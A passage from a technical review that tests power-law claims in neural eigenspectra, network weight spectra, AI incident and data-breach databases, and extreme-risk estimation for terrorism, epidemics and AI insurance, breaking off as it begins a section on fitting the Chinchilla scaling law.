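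The correction lowers the estimated dimensionality of the brain activity. Under the broken power law, 357 components account for 75% of the variance, compared with 902 under the 1/n law. The journal version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), keeps the broken power law and describes the activity as substantially lower-dimensional than earlier work suggested. Pospisil and Pillow chose the broken power law partly so they could compare it with the original theory, so a smoothly bending curve might fit just as well.

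Other results do not settle the shape of the eigenspectrum. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to 1 in monkeys, but with the older method and only 166 neurons. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reanalyzes the mouse data and estimates about 150 dimensions. This estimate supports Stringer and colleagues' broader finding that the activity is high-dimensional, a finding that does not depend on the eigenspectrum following a power law.

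Researchers who study artificial networks have an easier task. A network normally gives almost exactly the same activations when it processes the same text again, so there is little noise to remove. Researchers can also reduce the sampling error by using more text.

### Weight spectra and their critics

Martin and Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization concerns weights, which are fixed after training, rather than activations. For each layer's weight matrix W, they fit a power law with exponent α to the largest eigenvalues of WᵀW. They report that well-trained layers mostly have an α between 2 and 6, and they interpret lower values as overfitting and higher ones as too little training. α is appealing because anyone can compute it from the weights alone, without test data. Researchers have used it to decide which layers to prune and what learning rate to give each layer.

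The most direct test of the power law comes from Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*. They ran likelihood-ratio tests on the layers of two image models and three language models, using a threshold of 0.05. These are the combined results for all 345 layers:

| Rival | Power law better | Rival better | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 34 | 9 | 302 |
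| Log-normal | 0 | 20 | 325 |

The test never favored the power law over the log-normal, but this alone is not evidence against the power law, since a log-normal can approximate any power law. The comparison with the exponential is a bigger problem for the power-law claim, because in 302 layers the test could not distinguish the two. An exponential has no heavy tail, so there was little basis for interpreting α as a tail exponent in those layers.

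Mason-Williams and colleagues got clearer results from small networks. They trained 100 networks to recognize handwritten digits and pooled each layer's eigenvalues across the networks. In all six layers, the log-normal, the stretched exponential and the power law with a cut-off each fitted significantly better than the pure power law. The p-values are probably too small because the eigenvalues within each network are dependent. Pooling could also make the distribution depart from a pure power law if the networks had different exponents.

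They also tested whether α indicates quality. When they replaced a trained layer with random weights, some networks lost most of their accuracy while α stayed near 5, inside the supposedly good range. Other networks kept their accuracy when a layer was reset to its initial weights, although α moved far outside the range. The second result could still fit the theory, since the reset layer was untrained and the network did not need it, but this does not explain the damaged networks with a good α. In another experiment, networks reached high accuracy with all singular values (the square roots of these eigenvalues) fixed at 1, which gave an α of about 100,000.

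*Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) bases a rule for ending training on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between a layer's eigenvalues and the fitted power law, because this distance approaches zero if the power law is true. But the distance approaches zero only as the number of eigenvalues grows, and a matrix of fixed size has a fixed number of them. A small distance might still be a useful stopping signal, but it does not establish a power law without a comparison with simulated matrices.

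### What a sound claim would need

Mason-Williams and colleagues ran their tests on weights. For activations and features, neither Peter and Søgaard nor Ayonrinde compared the power law with a log-normal, and neither did Hu and Tang or Liu and colleagues in their rankings.

Researchers could use the standard procedure for firing frequencies, with some changes. They would count firings in many separate documents and resample whole documents in the bootstrap, because tokens from the same document are related. The rival distributions would include the log-normal and a power law that stops at a frequency of 100%.

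Researchers would also need to check whether the autoencoder creates the power-law shape. One control is to train the same autoencoder on artificial data in which all features are equally common, an option in SynthSAEBench. If the rank plot still shows a power law, the result for the language model is weak evidence about the model itself. Repeating the analysis with other sparsity rules and random starts would show how much the exponent depends on the training method.

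Eigenvalues need a different test:

1. Choose a candidate for the true spectrum, such as a power law, a broken power law or a smoothly bending curve.
2. Simulate activations with that spectrum, using the real number of units and tokens and a similar dependence between neighboring tokens.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of the simulated activations and refit the candidate to them.
4. Repeat this many times, and check whether the real eigenvalues lie further from their fitted curve than the simulated ones usually do.

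Researchers should run this test with and without the massive activations, and repeat it on wider models of the same family. If the power law reflects how these models represent text, it should extend to higher ranks in the wider models with about the same exponent. If the steep drop at the end always begins at the same fraction of the width, the limited number of units is the more likely cause.

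## Power-law claims about AI incidents

An AI incident has no single natural size. Before fitting a distribution, researchers have to choose whether to measure deaths, financial losses, people affected, a severity grade or press coverage. The choice can change the exponent, and a severity grade cannot have one.

### What counts as size

Deaths are a clear measure, but most AI incidents kill nobody, and a power law cannot include zeros. Financial losses have a meaningful scale, but in insurance records, deductibles and policy limits hide the true size of the smallest and largest losses (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*). The number of people affected is often a rough early estimate. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) mentions a data breach that early reports put at 200 million records and later ones at 3.1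 million.

A power-law exponent for one measure of incident size does not generally apply to another. Suppose the cost of a data breach grows as x^γ, where x is the number of stolen records. If the survival function for records falls with exponent α − 1, the survival function for costs falls with exponent (α − 1)/γ. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, cite estimates of γ = 0.76 for moderate breaches and γ = 0.3 from data that include larger ones. If α is 1.7 for records, costs have an α of 1.92 and an infinite mean when γ = 0.76, but an α of 3.33 and a finite mean and variance when γ = 0.3.

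### Severity grades

Many incident databases record severity as a rating. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyzes 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates severity from 0 to 5. Each incident has 30 ratings, one each for the direct, indirect and inferred severity of ten kinds of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and only 10 are rated 5.

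The ratings only put incidents in order, even though these counts may look like a tail. A 5 is worse than a 4, but nobody has established by how much. If the ratings are taken as sizes from 1 to 5, a line from the lowest grade to the highest gives an α of about 4. If each grade is ten times as severe as the one below, the same counts give an α of about 1.5. Both scales preserve the order of the grades, so the exponent depends on the numbers the analyst assigns. Giudici and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the order of the grades and the number of incidents in each.

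Grades may also measure something other than physical harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports. Of these, 33 were "negligible", 39 "minor" and three "substantial", so 96% fell into the two lowest grades. None was "severe", although the database includes fatal crashes involving Tesla and Uber vehicles. Abraham and colleagues explain that the field they used rates the impact on national security, which may have little to do with physical injury.

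For studying trends, the four severity grades have weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50. With these weights, the three substantial incidents account for 17% of the total severity. Changing the lowest three weights to 1, 10 and 100 would raise that share to 41%.

### The tail of RiskNet

Zhang and colleagues measure an incident's size by the number of news reports about it. This is a true count, so its distribution can have a power-law exponent. Their software sorted 264,776 reports into 54,386 clusters, each meant to represent one incident. About 30% of the clusters contain a single report and 67% contain between 2 and 20. About 1,900 contain more than 20, and the largest contains 151.

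The paper's evidence for a power law is that the tail of the survival plot is approximately straight, with an exponent of about 2.53. The paper does not state a lower bound or compare the power law with any other distribution. If the power law starts just above 20 reports, it covers less than a factor of ten in the number of reports.

The largest cluster is also much too small for a pure power law. The expected-maximum check from earlier gives these results for 1,900 clusters above 20 reports:

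| Meaning of 2.53 | α | Typical largest cluster | Expected clusters above 151 | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density exponent | 2.53 | 2,900 reports | about 90 | below 10^(−30) |
| Slope of the survival plot | 3.53 | 400 reports | about 12 | about 6 in a million |

The pure power law therefore fails whichever exponent Zhang and colleagues mean. A lower bound well above 20 might reduce the shortfall, but it would make the range even narrower.

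A log-normal with a median of 2.7 reports and σ = 1.12 matches the published summary figures fairly well. It reproduces the share of single-report clusters and the share above 20 reports, and its mean of 5.1 reports is close to the actual 4.87. The match is rough, because a proper fit would need the full list of cluster sizes. But even this log-normal predicts eight or nine clusters above 151 reports, so something may have prevented larger clusters from forming.

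The software is a likely cause. For each report, it retrieves the 150 reports with the most similar text and the 150 with the most similar event details, then merges the two lists. A classifier predicts which of these candidates describe the same incident as the original report. A report can join a cluster only if the classifier has linked it to every report already there.

If the two lists are identical, a report can have at most 150 links, and the largest possible cluster has 151 reports, which is the size of the largest cluster in RiskNet. This match suggests that the retrieval limit created the cut-off. Zhang and colleagues describe the tail as truncated but do not report this explanation. If the lists differ, a report can have up to 300 candidates, so larger clusters are possible. Rerunning the software with a higher limit would test whether the limit created the cut-off. Zhang and colleagues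 chose 150 because incidents in their training data rarely had more than 40 to 50 reports.

The rule for joining clusters also makes large incidents more likely to split. In tests, the classifier found 82% of the true links between reports. An incident with 10 reports has 45 pairs. If errors were independent, the chance of finding all 45 links would be about 0.015%. Real errors are probably correlated, so the actual chance should be higher, but it still falls as incidents get larger. On the test data, the software produced 476 clusters from 351 real incidents.

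When Zhang and colleagues used a looser rule that let reports join through a chain of links, more than 260,000 reports ended up in one cluster. The largest "incident" can have 151 reports or nearly all of them, depending on the rule.

### Coverage is not harm

Even a perfect count of news reports would measure attention rather than harm. A fake video of a celebrity could attract hundreds of articles, while a faulty benefits system that harms thousands of people might attract three. About two thirds of RiskNet's reports come from one licensed collection of Chinese news, so an incident's measured size also depends heavily on whether Chinese outlets covered it.

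Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database, which is based on press reports, with a more complete record. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report collisions within ten days. The correlation between monthly counts of these reports and of incidents in the database was only 0.12. Allowing for delays of up to six months raised it to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

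The two records sometimes moved in opposite directions. After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions fell to almost zero, but the number of autonomous-vehicle incidents in the database rose. These comparisons concern how many incidents the press reported, not how much coverage each received, but they still give little reason to use coverage as a measure of harm.

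### How reporting changes the tail

Missing incidents do not always bias the exponent. If a database misses 80% of incidents regardless of size, the sample is smaller but α stays the same. Edwards and colleagues cite informal surveys suggesting that 60% to 89% of security incidents go unreported, and see no obvious reason for the missing ones to differ in size. A fixed reporting threshold doesn't bias the exponent either if the analyst sets the fit's lower bound above it.

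The exponent does change if larger incidents are more likely to be reported. Suppose the chance of coverage grows with the square root of an incident's size. The recorded density is then proportional to

x^(−α)·x^(1/2) = x^(−(α − ½))

A true α of 2.4 would appear as 1.9, making a finite mean look infinite. The plot would remain perfectly straight up to the size at which every incident is reported, so a goodness-of-fit test could not detect the bias.

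The definition of an event can also change the recorded sizes. If hackers steal a million records from each of 100 companies through a shared supplier, a database could list one breach of 100 million records or 100 breaches of a million. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette consider 100 separate entries more informative, but those entries would not be independent.

The systems that cause incidents also change from year to year. If deployment grows and nothing else changes, there are more incidents, and the largest one tends to be bigger. At α = 2.5, doubling the number of incidents raises the typical maximum by about 60%. A record-breaking incident therefore does not prove that individual systems have become more dangerous. Researchers need a measure of use to separate growth in deployment from changes in risk. Abraham and colleagues used miles driven in California, where 39 recorded incidents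 over 23.4 million autonomous miles gave a rate of 1.67 per million miles. The monthly rate appeared to decline, but the trend was not statistically significant.

If newer systems have a different size distribution, a single exponent fitted to all years may not describe any of them. For example, if a dataset combines equal numbers of incidents from power laws with α = 2 and α = 3, the slope of the survival plot is 1.5 at the lower bound but only about 1.1 at ten times that size, because most of the larger incidents come from the heavier-tailed distribution (α = 2).

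Incident data for the latest years are usually incomplete because reports arrive late. The average delay between an autonomous-vehicle incident and its media report was 170 days. For data breaches, Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette found an average delay of 190 days in late 2012, but no clear relationship between delay and breach size. Recent breach data may therefore understate the number of events without distorting the power-law exponent.

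### Data breaches

Researchers have studied data breaches for longer than AI incidents, and they have a better measure of size, the number of records stolen. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) analyzed 956 breaches from 2000 to 2008. It found a power law above about 70,000 records, spanning more than three orders of magnitude, with a survival exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1, or an α of 1.7. It also fitted a stretched exponential and found that the extra parameter was unnecessary above this threshold.

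Edwards and colleagues studied 2,253 US breaches between 2005 and 2015 and reached a different conclusion. They fitted more than 20 distributions to breaches of all sizes, and the log-normal was the only one that a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did not reject (p = 0.21). If they used standard tables for the test, this p-value is too high. They note that the largest breaches deviate from the log-normal.

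The two results are more compatible than they seem. For malicious breaches, Edwards and colleagues fitted a log-normal with a median of 3,141 records and a σ of about 3.3. The slope of its density steepens from 1.3 at 70,000 records to 1.95 at 90 million, roughly the largest breach in the earlier data. A maximum-likelihood power-law fit to a large sample from the tail above 70,000 records would give an α of about 1.57, close to the 1.7 that Maillart and Sornette found. Edwards and colleagues describe the earlier power law as indistinguishable from the tail of their log-normal.

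The main disagreement is about the smaller breaches. The survival plot bends away from the power law for breaches of fewer than 70,000 records. Fitting a log-normal assumes this bend is real, while Maillart and Sornette think it reflects missing data. They estimate that infected home computers exposed about 50 million Americans to small thefts that never entered the database. If they are right, a good log-normal fit to all recorded breaches partly reflects how breaches are reported. A survey of small breaches could settle the question, but more data of the same kind would not.

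Maillart and Sornette later revised their claim in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015). The three studied 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each, from 2007 to early 2015, and found that a power law with an upper limit fits much better than one without (p ≈ 10^(−7)). They estimated the maximum at about 200 million records and expected it to grow by half within five years. Their estimate of α fell from 1.57 in 2007 to 1.37 in 2015, so the tail became heavier. Edwards and colleagues found no such trend, even when they looked only at breaches of at least 500,000 records.

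The later data of Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, which run to September 2017, include a breach of 3 billion records, 15 times the estimated maximum. The earlier test had shown that very large breaches were rarer in the sample than an unbounded power law predicts, but it could not show that larger ones were impossible. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette had warned that larger breaches were possible, pointing out that Facebook alone held data on 1.4 billion users. The log-normal also does poorly, since the version fitted to malicious breaches predicts a breach of 3 billion records only about once in 1,000 years.

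The finding that the tail is heavy has held up better. In the later data, one in ten breaches above 10,000 records exceeds a million, which corresponds to an α of about 1.5, similar to the earlier estimates. The studies still disagree about the exact form of the distribution, its upper limit and whether it is changing.

### Cyber events with many victims

Henderson and colleagues applied the standard tests to events that hit several organizations at once, such as the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. They used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 such events, covering over 5,000 claims. A manual check of 300 claims assigned to events found four errors. They measured an event's size by the number of organizations that filed claims, adjusted for differences in the number of claims per year.

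The power law, with an α of 1.74, passed the goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.524). The log-normal and the power law with a cut-off both fitted slightly better on average, but neither difference was significant. With so few events, all three remain plausible. Henderson and colleagues nevertheless used the pure power law for their forecasts, to explore the worst case.

Henderson and colleagues' conversion from victims to money is less certain than their fit. They assume that an event with 100 times as many victims as the largest in their data would cost 100 times as much, or about $200 billion. They treat this figure as an upper bound and note that the loss per record tends to fall as breaches get larger. If losses grew as the 0.76 power of victims, the exponent reported for records in moderate data breaches, the loss would be only 33 times as large, or about $66 billion. Victims and losses are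 clearly related in their data, since the four events with known losses of around $1 billion or more were all among the ten with the most victims. But CrowdStrike had the highest estimated loss and only the third-highest number of victims.

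## Estimating the risk of extreme events from a fitted tail

An analyst can estimate the risk of a very large event from a fitted tail with a few lines of arithmetic, but the estimate is often much less certain than the fit.

### From a tail to a probability

To estimate the risk of an event of size x or larger from n tail events:

1. Calculate the share of tail events that large, q = (x/x_min)^(−(α − 1)).
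2. Multiply by the number of tail events to get the expected number, m = n·q.
3. Convert this to the chance of at least one, 1 − e^(−m), which assumes that events are independent.

For a forecast, n is the number of tail events the analyst expects in the future period.

Clauset and colleagues fitted a power law to deaths in terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2006. In their data, 547 attacks killed at least 12 people, and α was 2.4 ± 0.2. The largest, the attack on New York on September 11, 2001, killed 2,749. Here is the calculation for an attack of that size, at the estimated α and one standard error either side:

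| α | Share of tail attacks | Expected number | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.15% | 0.81 | 55% |
| 2.4 | 0.05% | 0.27 | 24% |
| 2.6 | 0.02% | 0.09 | 9% |

The expected number varies ninefold over a range of two standard errors, because each one changes it by a factor of (x/x_min)^0.2, or about 3 here. For an attack ten times larger, the factor would be 4.7 and the spread 22-fold.

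If the lower bound were known exactly, the standard error would be only 0.06 and the spread would be less than twofold. The table also holds n and x_min fixed while α changes, but in reality all three change together, so repeating the whole fit on resampled data gives a better estimate.

### How much the choice of distribution matters

Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used a fitted tail to estimate the risk of an extreme attack from data on 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. They first removed the September 11 attack, so the largest remaining event had about 500 deaths. They then resampled the data 10,000 times. For each sample, they refitted the tail and calculated the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths, and they averaged the results.

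They also repeated the calculation with other distributions, since likelihood-ratio tests could not separate the power law from a log-normal (p = 0.78) or a stretched exponential (p = 0.44):

| Tail model | Chance of at least one, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, lower bound re-estimated | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Power law, lower bound fixed at 10 | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Stretched exponential, bound fixed at 10 | 19% | 12% to 27% |
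| Log-normal, bound fixed at 10 | 11% | 6% to 17% |

Clauset and Woodard chose not to average the models, because the usual averaging methods can hide uncertainty about the shape of the tail and give intervals that are too narrow. Their headline range of 11% to 35% covers only the models' central estimates, while the intervals together run from 6% to 67%.

The results also depend on how the analyst groups the data. The estimate was 35% for all attacks but 48% for international attacks alone, which make up 12% of the total. This would be impossible if both figures were exact, because the full set includes the international attacks. Fitting each weapon type separately and combining the results gave 56%.

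Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the question. Clauset and Woodard wanted to know whether an attack as large as September 11 was a statistical outlier, and at either 11% or 56% it was not. The difference would matter a great deal to an insurer setting a premium, because the expected number of such attacks is seven times higher at 56% than at 11%.

A forecast can depend even more on the number of events than on the distribution. Clauset and Woodard estimated the chance of another attack this large between 2012 and 2021. Assuming 2,000 deadly attacks a year, their estimates ranged from 19% for the log-normal to 46% for the power law. The range was 4% to 12% assuming 400 attacks a year, and 64% to 94% assuming 10,000.

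### The generalized Pareto distribution

Risk analysts often fit a broader family, the generalized Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which events exceed a threshold u:

P(X > u + w, given X > u) = (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here w is the excess over the threshold, σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail approaches a power law with ξ = 1/(α − 1), and if σ also equals ξu, it is exactly a power law starting at u. At ξ = 0 the distribution is exponential. If ξ is negative, no event can exceed u − σ/ξ. The mean is finite only if ξ is below 1, and the variance only if ξ is below 1/2, which are the same conditions as α above 2 and above 3. (Many papers on extreme risk write α for 1/ξ, which is α − 1 in the notation used here.)

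A theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan justifies using the generalized Pareto family. For a large class of distributions, the excesses over a threshold approach a member of this family as the threshold rises. The analyst can therefore estimate from the data whether the tail is heavy, exponential or bounded. But the theorem does not establish how high the threshold has to be, so a wide log-normal can still look like a power law.

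### Expected loss when α is near 2

The average size of a tail event grows without limit as α falls toward 2. For the terrorism data, the average is 32 deaths at α = 2.6, 42 at 2.4 and 72 at 2.2. It is infinite at 2.0, which is two standard errors below the estimate.

As α falls toward 2, a growing share of the expected loss also comes from events that may not be in the data. Events larger than x account for a share (x/x_min)^(−(α − 2)) of the total. Attacks larger than September 11 would cause 11% of expected deaths in the tail at α = 2.4, 34% at 2.2 and 76% at 2.05. The average of a sample with no such event will therefore be too low.

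Insurers face this problem with some kinds of claims. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (Albrecher and Beirlant, 2025) gives the example of marine liability claims, for which estimates of ξ run from 0.8 to 1.1. The corresponding α is between 1.91 and 2.25, so it is unclear whether the mean is finite. Regulators often base capital requirements on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) points out that this measure can be infinite for such losses, which makes it hard to interpret as an amount of capital.

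A contract with an upper limit has a finite price even when the fitted tail has an infinite mean. Reinsurers usually cover a layer, the part of each claim between a lower amount M and an upper amount M + L. The expected payment is the area under the survival function between those amounts. For a layer from 10 to 100 times x_min, the expected payment per tail claim is 0.98·x_min at ξ = 0.8 and 3.2·x_min at ξ = 1.1. Without the upper limit, it would be 2.2·x_min at ξ = 0.8 and infinite at ξ = 1.1. Even with the limit, uncertainty about ξ across this range changes the premium more than threefold.

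### Putting a limit on harm

No event can kill more people than are alive, so expected harm must be finite. The simplest correction counts every larger event as if it were exactly at the cap. If the cap is h times x_min, the average becomes

x_min·[1 + (1 − h^(−(α − 2)))/(α − 2)]

or x_min·(1 + ln h) when α is exactly 2. In multiples of x_min, this gives:

| α | No cap | Cap at 1,000 times x_min | Cap at 1 million times x_min |
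|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 2.2 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| 2.0 | Infinite | 7.9 | 15 |
| 1.8 | Infinite | 16 | 75 |
| 1.6 | Infinite | 38 | 630 |

The cap hardly matters at α = 2.5. At α = 1.6, the average depends mainly on where the analyst puts it.

Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a smoother correction. They replace each observation y with

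z = L − H·ln((H − y)/(H − L))

where L is the lower limit and H the upper one. For values far below H, z is almost equal to y, but as y approaches H, z goes to infinity. The analyst fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the z values, which have no upper limit, and converts the result back. This gives what they call the shadow mean, the average above the threshold L:

L + (H − L)·e^k·k^(1/ξ)·Γ(1 − 1/ξ, k), with k = σ/(ξH)

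where Γ is the incomplete gamma function, available in most statistical software.

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) applied this method to 565 conflicts over 2,000 years, with deaths scaled to today's population. They estimated ξ at 1.59, which would mean an infinite average if deaths had no upper limit. With that limit, H, set at 7.2 billion, they estimated an average of 36.9 million deaths for conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, compared with 17.7 million in the data. Raising H to 9 billion increased the estimate only to 40.4 million.

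The uncertainty about ξ is a bigger problem. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people. Only 25 were above their threshold of 200,000 deaths, and from these they estimated ξ at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. With their estimate of σ for these 25, the formula gives an average of about 57 million deaths above the threshold. (They report 20.1 million, apparently because they used the scale parameter for the whole distribution.) Changing ξ by one standard error in each direction, with σ fixed, gives averages from 14 million to 147 million.

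### Two opposite errors

Cirillo and Taleb are mainly concerned about tails that are too thin, which make extreme events look too unlikely. For the terrorism data, the power law predicts 0.27 attacks as large as September 11, while an exponential tail that starts at 12 deaths and has the same average, 42, predicts about 10^(−37).

The opposite error is to predict catastrophes from a power law that the data do not support, as happened with the largest solar flares. Corral (2020) reanalyzed the same 72 epidemics in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* and found no evidence favoring a power law over a log-normal. The log-normal fitted all 72 (p = 0.94), while the power law he fitted covered only the 43 that killed more than about 33,000 people. Samples he simulated from the log-normal looked just like the real data on the plots that Cirillo and Taleb used as evidence of an infinite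 mean.

The record is also incomplete. It contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, which is the largest of all. Corral got similar fits from the 50 epidemics between 1485 and 2000, so his result does not depend on the Black Death.

Capping deaths at the world's population removes most of the difference between the power law's infinite mean and the log-normal's finite one. Without a cap, the average epidemic in this dataset would kill infinitely many people under the power law and about 26 million under Corral's log-normal. With a cap of 7.7 billion, the averages are about 22 million and 14 million. The uncapped log-normal is also unrealistic for the largest epidemics, since it implies that about one epidemic in 2,700 would kill more people than exist, compared with one in 900 under the power law.

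Both capped averages are well above the historical average of 4.9 million. So the historical average probably still understates the risk, even though the power-law claim does not hold up to Corral's criticism.

### Models of extreme risk from AI

Incident databases do not yet support a reliable estimate of the tail of harm from AI, so researchers have proposed models that need less data. In these models, assumptions partly or wholly determine how heavy the tail is.

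Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests borrowing a distribution from a similar system that does not use AI, such as an older warehouse robot. The model then adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure, whose size comes from a heavy-tailed distribution with shape parameter ξ. Until data on the AI system become available, experts choose ε and ξ.

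The estimate of extreme risk therefore depends mostly on expert judgment. If experts put ε between 0.5% and 2% and α between 2.1 and 2.5, the expected loss from extreme failures varies by a factor of 15. Data would narrow this range slowly. With ε at 2%, a thousand uses would produce about 20 failures. If α were 2.5, the standard error of the estimated α would then be 0.34, which is too large to rule out an infinite mean.

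Perrier illustrates the method with a simulated delivery business that uses AI to forecast demand, pick goods and deliver them. In one version, when the business switched entirely to AI, the loss exceeded in only 5% of cases fell from 42.8 to 30.6, but the average loss in those cases rose from 50.5 to 63.1. The example shows how measures that ignore the far tail can mislead, but it is not evidence about real AI systems, because the simulation assumed rare, severe failures from the start.

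Some of the assumptions also don't work as intended. The "extreme" forecasting errors average 3.74, while the ordinary ones average about 8 in absolute size. Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers average losses, but in a second version of the simulation AI raised them from 39.6 to 43.9.

In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) tries to derive a heavy tail from theory. A control parameter c, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks on a system, varies at random. Below a critical value c\*, there is no loss. Above it, the system jumps to a new state, and the loss grows in proportion to (c − c\*)^k. The chance of a loss above y is then

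P(loss > y) = P(c > c\* + B·y^(1/k))

where B is a constant. The tail of the losses therefore depends on the assumed distribution of c. If k = 1 and c has an exponential tail, so do the losses. If the survival function of c falls as a power a, the survival function of the losses falls as a power a/k. Crossing a threshold does not produce a power law by itself.

Perrier's theorem also requires the offset B·y^(1/k) to shrink to zero as losses grow, but the offset grows too. It would shrink if losses instead grew without limit, in proportion to (c − c\*)^(−k), as c approached the threshold from above. Almost any distribution of c would then produce a power law with survival exponent 1/k. But this replaces an assumption about c with the assumption that a system just past the threshold can cause unlimited harm. The paper contains no data and does not estimate c\*, k or the distribution of c for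 any real system.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), which takes the insurers' perspective, estimates that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. The paper cautions that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions, but it also reports "signs of thickening tails", meaning that the worst incidents are becoming more severe.

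The evidence for thickening tails comes from individual cases. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, a solar company sued Google, alleging that false claims in its AI search results had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. More recent cases include lawsuits over deaths. These cases suggest that people now use AI where mistakes do more harm, but they do not measure a tail exponent. At α = 2.5, if the number of incidents doubled each year for two years, the typical largest loss would rise by a factor of 2.5 even if the tail stayed the same.

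Trout and colleagues also argue that if tails are heavy enough, an insurer can't reduce its risk by selling more policies. For independent losses with no upper limit, this happens only if their mean is infinite. With thin tails, the average of 1,000 losses is about 32 times more stable than a single loss. At α = 2.5, it is still about 10 times more stable. At α = 1.8, the mean is infinite and pooling increases the risk, because the average of 1,000 losses is typically more than five times larger than a typical single loss.

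Shared causes are a stronger reason to doubt that pooling will work. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could affect many policyholders at once. That would undermine pooling even if individual losses had thin tails.

### Events without precedent

A common objection to all these calculations is that past incidents provide no information about unprecedented ones. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) gives an example. As of 1864, no US president had been killed in office, so a forecast based only on history would have been zero such deaths over the next 40 years, but three presidents were killed in that period.

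A record of zero does not imply a risk of zero. After 75 years without a killing since 1789, the 95% confidence limit still allowed a rate of up to 4% a year, or 1.6 killings in 40 years. At that rate, the chance of three or more is about 22%, so what happened was compatible with the earlier record, though not with a forecast of zero.

Smaller events can also provide information about larger ones. When Clauset and Woodard removed the September 11 attack from their data, the largest remaining event was less than a fifth of its size, yet the estimated chance of an attack as large as September 11 was still at least 11% under every model. They got similar results from data that ended in 1998.

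This reply works for events larger than any on record, if the same process produces large and small events. It works less well for new kinds of events. A record of faulty chatbots contains little information about an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon. Clauset and Woodard acknowledge that their method assumes a stable process and that technology and politics change. The assumption is harder to defend for AI. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months.

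Insurers sometimes price risks that have no past losses. Albrecher and Beirlant describe how insurers combine data on related risks with expert opinion. Trout and colleagues say that insurers' prices for nuclear power were remarkably accurate by the 1970s despite very little data. Developers of a new AI system can also run many test queries before release and extrapolate from the results to rarer failures.

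Estimates of extreme risk should separate what comes from data from what comes from judgment. Suppose a fitted tail gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per decade, but an expert thinks there is a 5% chance that new systems will behave so differently that the true figure is 10%. The combined estimate is about 0.6%. More than four fifths of that comes from the expert's judgment, so a more precise fit to past incidents would barely change it.

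## Fitting a scaling law to training runs

Fitting a scaling law by regression often means estimating five constants from a few dozen training runs, and the search for them can fail without any visible sign. One of the field's most influential papers contained such an error for two years before anyone corrected it.

### The formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the formula that most researchers now use:

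L(N, D) = E + A/N^α_N + B/D^α_D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. Fitting the law means estimating E, A, B and the two scaling exponents.

Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to know how to divide a computing budget between size and data. Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so a larger model leaves room for fewer tokens. At the best division, a 1% increase in size would lower the loss by as much as a 1% increase in data:

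α_N·A/N^α_N = α_D·B/D^α_D

Combined with the budget, this means that the best model size grows as C^a, where

a = α_D/(α_N + α_D)

This allocation exponent strongly affects how a training budget should be split between model size and text. At a = 0.5, a budget 100 times larger should go to a model 10 times larger, trained on 10 times as much text. At 0.73, the value from Kaplan and colleagues, the model should be 29 times larger but trained on only 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found a value near 0.5. To test it, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher, a model four times larger with the same training budget.

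### Why a straight line fails

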